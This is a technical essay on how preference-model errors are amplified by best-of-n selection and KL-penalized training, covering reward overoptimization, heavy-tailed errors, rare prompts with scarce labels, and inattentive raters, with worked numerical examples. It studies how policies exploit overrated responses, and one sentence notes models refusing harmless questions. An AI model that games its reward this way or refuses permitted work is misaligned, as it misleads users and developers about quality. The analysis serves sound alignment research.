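A preference model may badly overrate a kind of response that the reference policy almost never gives. This mistake hardly changes the average error, but optimization selects for such responses. We can calculate how common an overrated response may become under the two standard optimization methods. These calculations use a fixed prompt, which can be an ordinary one. Rare prompts, for which labels are scarce, are a separate problem.

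### Choosing the best of n responses

The simplest method, best-of-$n$, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Let $\delta$ be the probability that a single response from the reference policy belongs to some overrated set. Best-of-n can return a member of that set only if at least one of the $n$ drafts belongs to it, so this happens with a probability of at most

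$$1-(1-\delta)^n \;\le\; n\delta.$$

The same reasoning applies to any single response, so best-of-n can't multiply a response's probability by more than $n$. If every member of the set outscores everything else, the left-hand side is the exact probability that the final answer comes from the set. For an overrated set with a probability of 0.1%, this is 9.5% at $n = 100$ and 63% at $n = 1{,}000$.

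*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to show that a fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores is very hard to detect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$. A developer who tests with $n = 32$ would see the set in the example at most 3% of the time, so the test would be a poor guide to what happens at $n = 1{,}000$.

The factor can also multiply over several rounds. Suppose a developer trains the policy to imitate its own best-of-100 choices and then picks the best of 100 responses from the new policy. If the imitation is exact, this is equivalent to picking the best of 10,000 responses from the original policy.

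### Training with a KL penalty

The KL-regularized objective has no such cap. Its solution weights each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so overrating a set of responses by $\Delta$ points multiplies the odds of sampling from that set by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

Suppose the set has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, $\Delta = 2$, and all other responses have equal scores. With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the new probability is

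$$\frac{10^{-6}\, e^{10}}{1 - 10^{-6} + 10^{-6}\, e^{10}} \approx 2.2\%.$$

Best-of-n would need about 22,000 drafts to do the same. The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ the probability rises to only 7 in a million, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches 99.8%.

The penalty permits this because KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, and 98% of those are almost as likely as before. The divergence in the example with $\beta = 0.2$ is only 0.19 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is also 0.19 for $n = 2$. Picking the better of two drafts can at most double a response's probability. Two policies can therefore have the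 same KL divergence from the reference policy even though one of them makes a particular response 20,000 times as likely. A developer who monitors only the divergence during training cannot tell them apart.

### Coverage

Both calculations are cases of a general bound. Let $e(y)$ be the size of the preference model's error on response $y$, meaning the distance between its score $\hat r$ and the true value $r^*$. The average error on the policy's own responses is the average error on the reference policy's responses, reweighted by the density ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$:

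$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, e(y)\right] \le \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e(y)].$$

In the one-in-a-million example, the average error under the reference policy is two millionths of a point. The largest ratio is about 21,600, and the average error under the trained policy is 0.043 points, which equals the bound.

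When developers collect comparisons on responses from the reference policy, the ratio measures how well that data covers the trained policy's responses. If the trained policy mostly gives responses that are common in the data, the largest ratio is small, and a low average error on the data means a low average error on the trained policy's responses too. If the trained policy favors responses that the data almost never contains, the ratio is large and coverage is poor. If it gives a response that the reference policy never gives, the ratio is infinite and the bound does not limit the error.

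A bound based on the largest ratio can be needlessly loose, since that ratio may belong to a response the policy rarely produces. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also uses the average density ratio, $C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error under the reference policy, the average error under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$. For best-of-n, no ratio exceeds $n$, so $C(\pi) \le n$ and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$.

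A larger $n$ has a benefit too, because it makes a good response more likely to be among the drafts. Let $C^*$ be the average density ratio of a good policy that one would like to match. It is high if the reference policy rarely produces what the good policy would say. If true values lie between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that the regret of best-of-n is at most of the order

$$\frac{C^* \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

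provided that $n$ is large enough compared with $C^*$. To see the trade-off, leave out the logarithm and all constants and take $C^* = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. At $n = 100$ the two terms are 0.1 each. At $n = 10{,}000$ the first has almost vanished but the second has grown to 1, which is as bad as regret can get.

Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret of best-of-n grows like $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, so the second term is not just an artifact of a loose proof. They also show that even with the best choice of $n$, its regret can shrink only as fast as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. If the preference model's error fell by a factor of 1,000, the regret of best-of-n would then fall by a factor of 100, while the regret of the best possible method would fall by a factor of 1,000.

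Their own method reaches that optimum by giving less weight to high scores. It multiplies each response's probability by $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$, where $\lambda$ is set so that the probabilities sum to one. The weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the one-in-a-million example, with $\beta = 0.2$, the overrated set becomes 11 times as likely instead of 22,000 times, though the two values of $\beta$ belong to different penalties and aren't strictly comparable. Linear weights solve an objective with a chi-squared penalty, which averages the density ratio instead of its logarithm, so a single huge ratio adds much more to the penalty.

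In practice, the benefit depends on the quality of the preference model. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answer grade-school math problems and picked from up to 8,192 answers. With OASST, a weak preference model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single random answer, and linear weights changed it by less than the margin of error. With the stronger ArmoRM, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and linear weights by 12.4%.

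Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found much the same with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. Results from best-of-n typically improved at first and then declined, while results from linear weights did not decline but stopped improving early. They propose choosing the weights separately for each prompt. Their method uses nearly linear weights when many responses score near the maximum, and nearly exponential weights when high scores are rare, because linear weights would seldom select a rare excellent response. Across 500 prompts, the distribution of scores near the maximum varied widely, so a fixed rule will optimize too strongly for some prompts and too weakly for others. But the method uses only the scores, and a rare high score can be an error by the preference model.

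### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if a preference model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the frequency of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while its divergence from the reference policy approaches zero.

Suppose that a share $1/t^3$ of the reference policy's responses score above $t$, for every large $t$. A policy that increases this share to $1/t$ raises the average score by at least about one point, since $t \times 1/t = 1$. Its divergence from the reference policy is about 0.013 nats at $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.00003 nats at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the extreme scores are pure error, the true value of the policy's responses barely changes. With a light tail, where the share above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same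 gain requires a divergence of about one nat, however large $t$ becomes.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it. They doubt, however, that errors are independent in practice.

The preference models tested seemed to have light tails. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A direct search for token sequences with extreme scores found one that scored 1.9 points above an ordinary response, but it was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.02. This is some evidence that KL penalties were not failing in this way in 2024. It doesn't rule out the one-in-a-million example, in which an error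 of just 2 points was enough because the overrated responses were much more probable than that sequence.

### Are the highest-scored responses any good?

Best-of-n depends only on how scores rank the responses, so the size of an extreme error matters less to it than what sits at the top of the ranking. Let $u$ be a response's rank, the share of responses to the same prompt that score lower, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of responses at that rank. Gui and colleagues start from the identity

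$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du,$$

where $V(n)$ is the average true value of the response that best-of-n returns. The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the highest of $n$ random ranks. At $n = 1$ all ranks count equally, but at $n = 64$ nearly half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that more drafts can lower $V$ only if $Q$ falls somewhere, so that some higher-scored responses are worse than lower-scored ones.

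When true values lie within a fixed range and errors are independent of them, whether $Q$ falls depends on the tails of the error distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, best-of-n keeps improving toward the best possible value. If they have exponential (Laplace) tails, it levels off above the average. With heavier tails, such as those of Student's $t$, it eventually falls back to the value of a random response.

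Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-$n$ fail if they are not independent of whether an answer is correct. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. The preference model ranks 67% of correct–incorrect pairs correctly, and an answer that scores 1 is more likely right than wrong. But among answers that score 6, incorrect ones outnumber correct ones by about 1,500 to 1, because incorrect answers' scores are more spread out. With enough drafts, best-of-$n$ therefore does worse than picking at random. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with errors of this kind, the preference model ranked 83% of pairs correctly and results still declined as $n$ grew.

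To look for such failures in real preference models, Gui and colleagues use a measure that they call tail excess. In its general form it is the average of $Q(u)$ over the top ranks, minus the average true value of all responses:

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u) - \mathbb{E}[r^*]\big)\, du.$$

If this measure is negative, the responses above rank $\tau$ are worse than random ones. Stretching or compressing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the measure, but estimating it requires knowing which responses are actually good.

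They applied the measure to public data on 13 preference models and five tasks with checkable answers: competition math, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, instruction following and Python programming. Each prompt had 32 responses, and the measure compared the four highest-scored with all 32. Tail excess was negative for six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on the programming task, MBPP+.

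On that task, Eurus-RM-7B did best at $n = 2$, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower by $n = 32$. For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, any selection reduced accuracy. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 17 points worse than choosing at random for Starling and InternLM2, and 8 points worse for Nemotron. The incorrect programs that the six models scored highest were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs. They were also more often valid Python and more often accompanied by explanations outside the code. They looked polished, but this doesn't prove that polish caused the high scores.

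These failures came from preference models that were inaccurate overall, not only at their highest scores. The six models ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly on this task, so an ordinary average-case test would have exposed the failures too. Gui and colleagues checked this by splitting the data for each combination in half. They used one half to estimate the risk and choose a limit on $n$, and the other to see whether the limit helped. It clearly did in 9 of 130 tests. Predictors of such a rare outcome are usually compared by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the limit helped gets a higher estimated risk than one where it didn't. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and rank accuracy had 0.972, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of the highest scores, which can be computed without correct answers, had an AUC of 0.355, worse than guessing. This is evidence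 against estimating the risk from scores alone, although Gui and colleagues could not test Best-of-Tails itself on these data.

Tail excess adds a link to particular values of $n$. On the six failing combinations, the limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A softer selection rule, which usually but not always picks high-ranked responses, did equally well.

Such a test can only partly reassure a developer, for two reasons. First, the result depends on which model wrote the responses being scored. On MBPP+, the tail excess of Eurus was +0.13 for programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.13 for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Second, 32 responses per prompt provide little information about the top 0.1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that no test up to a given $n$ can rule out a decline at a larger $n$.

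### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Shang and colleagues identified errors that are harmless or helpful under policy gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models. These errors are exceptions to the apparent rule that any overrated response becomes a problem once optimization is strong enough. The results concern behavior during training, while the factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to the exact optimum.

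In their simplest model, each response has its own adjustable log-weight, which grows at a rate equal to the response's current probability times its advantage (its score minus the policy's current average score). A response with a probability of one in a million therefore takes about 10,000 times as long to double in probability as one with a probability of 1% and the same advantage. This holds even with exact gradients, which account for every possible response. Real training uses samples, which usually won't include such a rare response.

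Shang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let the preference scores differ from the true values by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of responses with initial probability $p$. Then training on the wrong scores and training on the true values give policies within a total-variation distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$, provided that

$$p \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10 B^2 T}},$$

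where $B$ is the length of the longest vector of features that describes a response. The guarantee weakens very quickly with time. For $B = 1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the set may have a probability of up to about one in two million at $T = 1$, but only one in fifty billion at $T = 2$. Beyond that, an error may still be harmless, but this theorem doesn't show it.

A rare overrated response can be harmless in a short training run but harmful when a developer applies best-of-n to the same scores, because best-of-n is likely to select it once $n$ is near $1/\delta$. The error may also not be isolated, because responses share features in a neural network, so raising the probability of one also raises those of similar ones. If a preference model overrates a common trait, such as confident wording, the policy can learn the trait from ordinary responses and carry it over to rare and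 harmful ones.

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by giving less weight to errors on improbable responses, but this did not consistently improve predictions of how well the trained policy would do. Ignoring wrong rankings when all the rejected responses score below the policy's average worked better. Training generally makes such responses less likely, so their exact order matters little.

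One of Shang and colleagues' simulations shows how underrating a mediocre response can speed up training. The best response has a true value of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the mediocre response starts out more likely than the best. With accurate scores, the policy first moves almost all of its probability to the mediocre response, then stalls because the gradient nearly vanishes when one response dominates. If the preference model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. This error avoids a delay that grows without limit as the best response's initial probability approaches zero.

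Shang and colleagues found the same effect in a real language model, using rewards checked by a program instead of a preference model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formal constraints at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. When each constraint earned half a point and one was much easier for the initial policy, the policy sometimes learned only the easy one. Giving a point only for satisfying both could teach it both. In some other cases, however, half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

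Underrating a mediocre response also helps only when the policy is learning, because it can keep the policy from stalling on that response. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so it gets no such benefit. If the best response isn't among the $n$ drafts, underrating the mediocre one may just give the user a bad answer instead.

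## Why rare prompts are learned poorly

A preference model may misjudge a rare kind of prompt because it has too few labels for such prompts, or because the people who labeled them overlooked something. Collecting more comparisons makes up for a shortage of labels, but it can reinforce a mistake that the labelers share.

### Few labels and little weight

If developers label $n$ comparisons on random prompts, a slice that makes up a share $\alpha$ of all prompts receives about $n\alpha$ labels. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR.) With one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's preference model, a 1% slice would get about 330 labels, a 0.1% slice 33 and a 0.01% slice 3. If 60% of people prefer one kind of response on the 0.1% slice, a majority of the 33 labels would still favor the other kind about one time in eight. Test sets also contain few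 rare prompts. A random sample of 1,865 prompts, the size of the benchmark that Malik and colleagues built, would contain about two from the 0.1% slice.

Rare prompts have little influence on training because every comparison counts equally in the average loss. Suppose a slice of rare prompts makes up 0.1% of the comparisons, and a model scores every pair in it as a tie. Its log loss on the slice is 0.69. Getting each pair right by 2 points would lower that to 0.13, but would lower the average loss by only 0.0006. If the model lacks the capacity to fit everything, training will accept worse accuracy on the slice for any larger reduction in the average loss from ordinary prompts. A pair misordered by 3 points has about eight times the gradient weight of a pair ordered correctly by 2 points, but that doesn't make up for ordinary pairs being a thousand times as common.

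*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that preference models give overconfident and inconsistent scores in rare cases because the parts that handle those cases get too little training signal. This assumes that preference models have parts specialized for rare cases. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), adds that the training datasets are usually small and heavily weighted toward common cases, and that the resulting language models tend to hedge on obscure questions or refuse harmless ones.

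Having few labels for a rare kind of prompt matters less when the same rule determines which responses people prefer there as on other prompts. A model that has learned from thousands of comparisons that people prefer correct arithmetic probably needs few labels on converting obscure currencies. The model does need labels from the rare prompts themselves when the usual rule fails on them, for example when people prefer a refusal to the detailed answer they would normally want.

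### How many labels settle one question

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives a lower bound for a slice of prompts about which other prompts provide no information. In the derivation, two possible worlds, + and −, differ only in which response is better on the slice: $a$ in world + and $b$ in world −. The learner has to find out from labels which world it is in. Let $\gamma$ be the value it loses, averaged over all prompts, if it adopts the best policy for the wrong world. When true values lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is at most $\alpha$, the slice's share of all prompts, so even a completely wrong policy on a 1% slice lowers average value by at most 0.01.

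On the slice, a label favors $a$ with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in world + and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in world −. Elsewhere labels are coin flips in both worlds. The information in one slice label is the KL divergence between its two possible distributions:

$$\kappa(\varepsilon) = 2\varepsilon \log\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon) \approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

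For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which means a 60 to 40 split, this is 0.081 nats. Among $n$ random prompts, about $n\alpha$ belong to the slice, so the labels give at most $n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)$ nats in total. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard result in statistics, turns this into a limit on any decision rule. Averaged over the two worlds, the probability of picking the wrong one is at least $\tfrac14 e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the total information. Since a wrong pick costs $\gamma$, every learner's regret in the worse of the two worlds is at least

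$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}.$$

Gaikwad also gives a procedure that works, which is to take a majority vote over $T$ slice labels. It picks the wrong world with probability at most $e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$, so the regret is no more than $\eta$ once

$$T = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the regret has to fall to a tenth of $\gamma$. The formula gives $T \approx 115$ labels on the slice, which takes about 11,500 draws because only one random prompt in a hundred belongs to the slice. This guarantee is conservative, since a direct calculation shows that a majority vote needs only about 40 labels, or 4,000 draws. The lower bound is even looser, as it rules out only learners with fewer than about 11 slice labels. That bound falls tenfold with every 28 additional labels.

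The number of draws required grows quickly as the slice shrinks or the labels get noisier. With a 55 to 45 split, the guarantee requires 460 labels and 46,000 draws. With the original split but a slice of 0.1%, 115 labels are still enough, but finding them takes 115,000 draws.

Gaikwad describes $n$ as a number of queries, but the proof counts random prompts, whether or not the learner has them labeled. If $n$ counted only labels, a learner could skip ordinary prompts and use all $n$ labels on the slice, and $\alpha$ would disappear from the exponent. A flag that recognizes the slice's prompts therefore reduces how many labels are needed, but the learner must still draw as many prompts. People label 115 comparisons instead of 11,500, while a program screens all 11,500 prompts. The saving is still large because screening costs far less than human judgment.

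A flag that catches only half of the slice doubles the number of draws. False alarms waste labels, and they also weaken the vote if nobody can tell them from real hits. When half of the flagged prompts are false alarms, the average lean of the labels is halved, so the same guarantee takes four times as many labels. One way to build a flag, Gaikwad suggests, is to train two preference models on different data and mark the prompts on which they disagree. This would miss any mistake that both models learned from labels with the same error.

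These numbers come from a working paper that describes experiments but reports no results. Its setting is very stylized, because a single yes-or-no answer covers the whole slice. A slice that raised fifty unrelated questions would need roughly fifty times as many labels. On the other hand, real preference models can often learn something about a slice from ordinary prompts, which this setting rules out.

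The paper's definition of the labels also contains a slip. Under this definition, a label in world − favors the truly better response with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. The better response there is $b$, so the label favors $a$ with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, exactly as in world +. Taken literally, the two worlds produce identical labels, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The proof works only if labels lean toward the better response in both worlds, so the bound measures the effect of scarce data when labels are right more often than not. Under the literal definition, the problem would instead be systematic labeling error in world −.

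### Close and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers an account of how systematic errors arise. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in value between two responses as a person would judge it after considering all the relevant information. In Xing's model, the log odds that the person picks the better response are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

The attention multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ measures how strongly the difference affects the choice, and is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. It is high when a flaw is obvious and low when finding it takes effort. The default $\eta$ (not the regret target above) covers influences unrelated to value, such as the order of the responses or their format. The equation is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of acquiring it. Xing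 uses the equation as a simplified model and does not fully derive it from that theory.

Suppose $\eta = 0$ and two answers to a medical question differ only in a slightly clearer sentence, with $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. People pick the better one 52.5% of the time. Now suppose one answer gives a dangerous dose, so $\Delta = 2$, but few raters check the dose, so $\beta = 0.05$. People again pick the better one 52.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model therefore learns a gap of 0.1 in both cases, even though the true gap in the second is 20 times larger. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the learned gap multiplies the safer answer's odds by only 2.7, whereas the true gap of 2 would multiply them by nearly 500 million.

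When $\eta = 0$ and $\beta$ is above zero, enough labels will still show which answer is better. To tell $\Delta = \delta$ from $\Delta = -\delta$ with an error probability of at most $e$, any method needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2e)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}$$

labels. For the dangerous dose and $e = 10\%$, that is 256 labels on this one question. If raters noticed the full difference ($\beta = 1$), a majority of three would do. Halving attention quadruples the requirement, and with no attention at all the labels are coin flips.

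The rarer a prompt is, the more random draws it takes to collect enough labels for it. In Gaikwad's example, replacing the 60 to 40 split with 52.5 to 47.5 raises the number of labels needed for the guarantee from 115 to about 1,850, and the number of random draws needed to collect them to about 185,000. Even with that many labels, we can estimate only the product $\beta\Delta$. This is enough to tell which answer is better, but not by how much unless $\beta$ is known from another source.

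Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most people prefer the better response in every pair. Xing's example has three responses to one prompt, with true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. People pick A over B 60% of the time (log odds of 0.4), A over C 60% (0.4) and B over C 88% (2.0). The last margin is larger because C's flaw is much easier to see next to B. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, since leads of 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C imply a lead of 2.4 for A over C. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B scores higher than A because it beats C so often. More data in the same proportions would make these scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

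To look for such inconsistencies in real data, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes between 32 models. Scores for the models left 4.2% of the variation in log odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is real but tiny, about 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for noise.

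This is weak evidence for the attention model. The votes combine many users and prompts, and that mixture can produce cycles even if everyone pays full attention. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level. Leaving ties out may be reasonable, though. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) found that ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings usually improved predictions of later votes. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. Both answers to an easy query may be good, so many of these ties probably occurred because the answers were similar in quality, not because voters missed a difference.

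*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that raters can pay little attention. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then justify their choices, but sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The participants missed 91% of 200 swaps.

Wu also trained preference models on data with 30% of the labels reversed. The models' score gaps stayed largely intact when the reversed pairs were those with the largest score margins, but nearly disappeared when they were those with the smallest. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of how much they harm the model. Pairs with hidden differences tend to have small margins because their responses look close in quality.

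Xing proposes recording how long raters take, since a label gives almost no information about the size of the difference between two options. In a laboratory task, people comparing the angles of bars took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) also report in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that using response times improves preference learning, in theory and in experiments with images.

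The evidence for text is less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) found response times useless as a signal of preference strength in MultiPref, a set of comparisons between language-model responses, possibly because raters also had to answer other questions. Agreement among four raters worked better and raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 points. But neither signal is likely to expose a flaw that nobody notices, since raters spend no extra time on it and may all agree on the wrong response.

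### More labels or better-informed evaluators

More labels correct an error caused by a small sample if most people would choose the better response. They make the error more likely when the default outweighs the part of the difference that people notice. Suppose the answer with the dangerous dose is also longer and more confident, so that $\eta = -0.5$. The log odds of choosing the safe answer are then $-0.5 + 0.05 \times 2 = -0.4$, and only 40% of raters choose it. The majority of 115 labels will favor the dangerous answer about 99% of the time.

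Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared the value of more ratings with the value of better ones. They had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Single ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, and majority votes over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence were correct 80.6% of the time. If every rater had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority vote of five would have been correct about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that many raters were wrong about the same sentences.

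When raters from the same pool had more practice, their single ratings were correct 82.7% of the time, so one practiced rater did better than the earlier majority. On 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure, showing raters search results and quotations initially raised the accuracy of single ratings from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence made no significant difference with practiced raters, and adding the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Shared mistakes are harder to find in many preference questions because, unlike these factual questions, they have no known answers.

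*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of an evaluator who judges several pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. More than one reward function then fits the feedback perfectly, an ambiguity that would not exist if the evaluator had seen the flaw. In some other cases, a learner that knows what the evaluator believes about the code can still recover the right reward.

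How developers distribute the labels also matters. Suppose one style of answer is better by 0.3 points on 90% of prompts and worse by 5 points on the rest. With one label per prompt, that style wins 52% of comparisons, although it is worse by 0.23 points on average. A single label can't show whether a loss was narrow or disastrous. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that several labels from the same user on the same task solve this problem for rankings by average value, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. A preference model has the same problem wherever it fails to recognize the exceptional prompts. Repeated labels still can't reveal a flaw that the user misses every time.

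Reweighting, which gives the slice's comparisons a larger weight $w$ in the loss, can't repair wrong labels either. If a share $p$ of the labels favors the better response and $s$ is its lead in score, the slice's loss is

$$w\big[-p\log\sigma(s) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-s)\big],$$

which is smallest at $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for every positive $w$. With $p = 0.4$, the best fit puts the dangerous answer 0.4 points ahead whether the weight is 1 or 100. A larger weight helps if the labels are right and ordinary prompts crowd them out, but here it makes the model reproduce the raters' mistake more faithfully. DRO, which raises the weight of high-loss comparisons automatically, can have the same effect on mislabeled pairs.

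## When a worst-case target changes the learned model

Giving rare prompts more weight can help when their labels are correct, but it may leave the learned model unchanged. A worst-case target changes the model only when reducing error on some prompts increases it on others.

### Policies that treat every prompt separately

If training could set a policy's response probabilities for each prompt without affecting other prompts, the best answer to a tax law question would be the same whether such questions made up 10% of all prompts or 0.01%.

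The KL-regularized objective makes this precise. Let $V_x(\pi)$ be the average score of the policy's responses to prompt $x$, minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference policy on that prompt. Substituting the exact solution $\pi_r$ gives

$$V_x(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero for $\pi_r$ and positive for any other policy. So $\pi_r$ has the highest possible value on every prompt. It therefore maximizes both the average over any mix of prompts and the minimum over any set of prompts or groups.

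Ramesh and colleagues prove this for groups of people, assuming that the prompt names the group, the policy can be any function of that prompt, the reward function is fixed, and the objective includes the KL penalty. Their Proposition 2 also claims that a robust policy step with an ordinary reward step leads to the same group-robust DPO loss as a robust reward step with an ordinary policy step, but the proof doesn't fully support this. It shows that a robust policy step leaves the formula linking policy and scores unchanged, but the maximum over groups still comes from the reward step. If the reward step used the average log loss instead, substituting the formula into it would give ordinary DPO. Under these assumptions, robustness in the policy step alone therefore adds nothing, and the same is true of the policy target of Mandal and colleagues.

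The worst-case target can also have solutions that are worse than $\pi_r$. If the best achievable values on two prompts are 1 and 3, a policy that reaches 1 on both has the same minimum as $\pi_r$ but scores 2 points lower on the second prompt. The average target rules this policy out if the second prompt has any weight.

Similarly, if a preference model can score every pair separately, reweighting a pair does not change its best score gap. If the labels may also shift, the gap changes, but the order of the two responses may not. For example, if people split 60 to 40 and the worst case can move that split by up to 5 points, the best score gap falls from 0.41 to 0.20, and the majority's response still scores higher. Hu and colleagues proved more generally, for f-divergences, that a classifier that can take any form still has a worst-case solution that predicts the more likely label. When the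 order stays the same and the gap shrinks, picking the higher-scored response gives the same result, but a policy trained with a KL penalty moves less toward that response.

### What makes prompts compete

Real models use the same parameters for all prompts. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, that $\theta = 1$ is ideal for 90% of the data and $\theta = -1$ for the other 10%, and that the loss on each group is the squared distance from its ideal. The average loss is $0.9(\theta-1)^2 + 0.1(\theta+1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0.8$. The larger of the two groups' losses is lowest at $\theta = 0$.

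| Target | $\theta$ | Loss on the 90% | Loss on the 10% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| Mixed, $\chi = 0.2$ | 0.44 | 0.31 | 2.07 | 0.49 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either, with separate parameters | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ramesh and colleagues propose a mixed target for cases where the worst-case target hurts average performance too much. It gives weight $1-\chi$ to the average loss and $\chi$ to the largest group loss. Here the solution is $\theta = 0.8 - 1.8\chi$ for $\chi$ up to 4/9, and 0 for larger $\chi$.

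The worst-case solution would still be 0 if the minority made up 1% of the data, because it depends only on the most extreme preferences. A few examples can therefore move it far. If 0.1% of the data favored $\theta = -5$, the worst-case solution would move to −2 and the majority's loss would rise from 1 to 9, even if those examples were mislabeled. The average-case solution would move only from 0.80 to 0.79.

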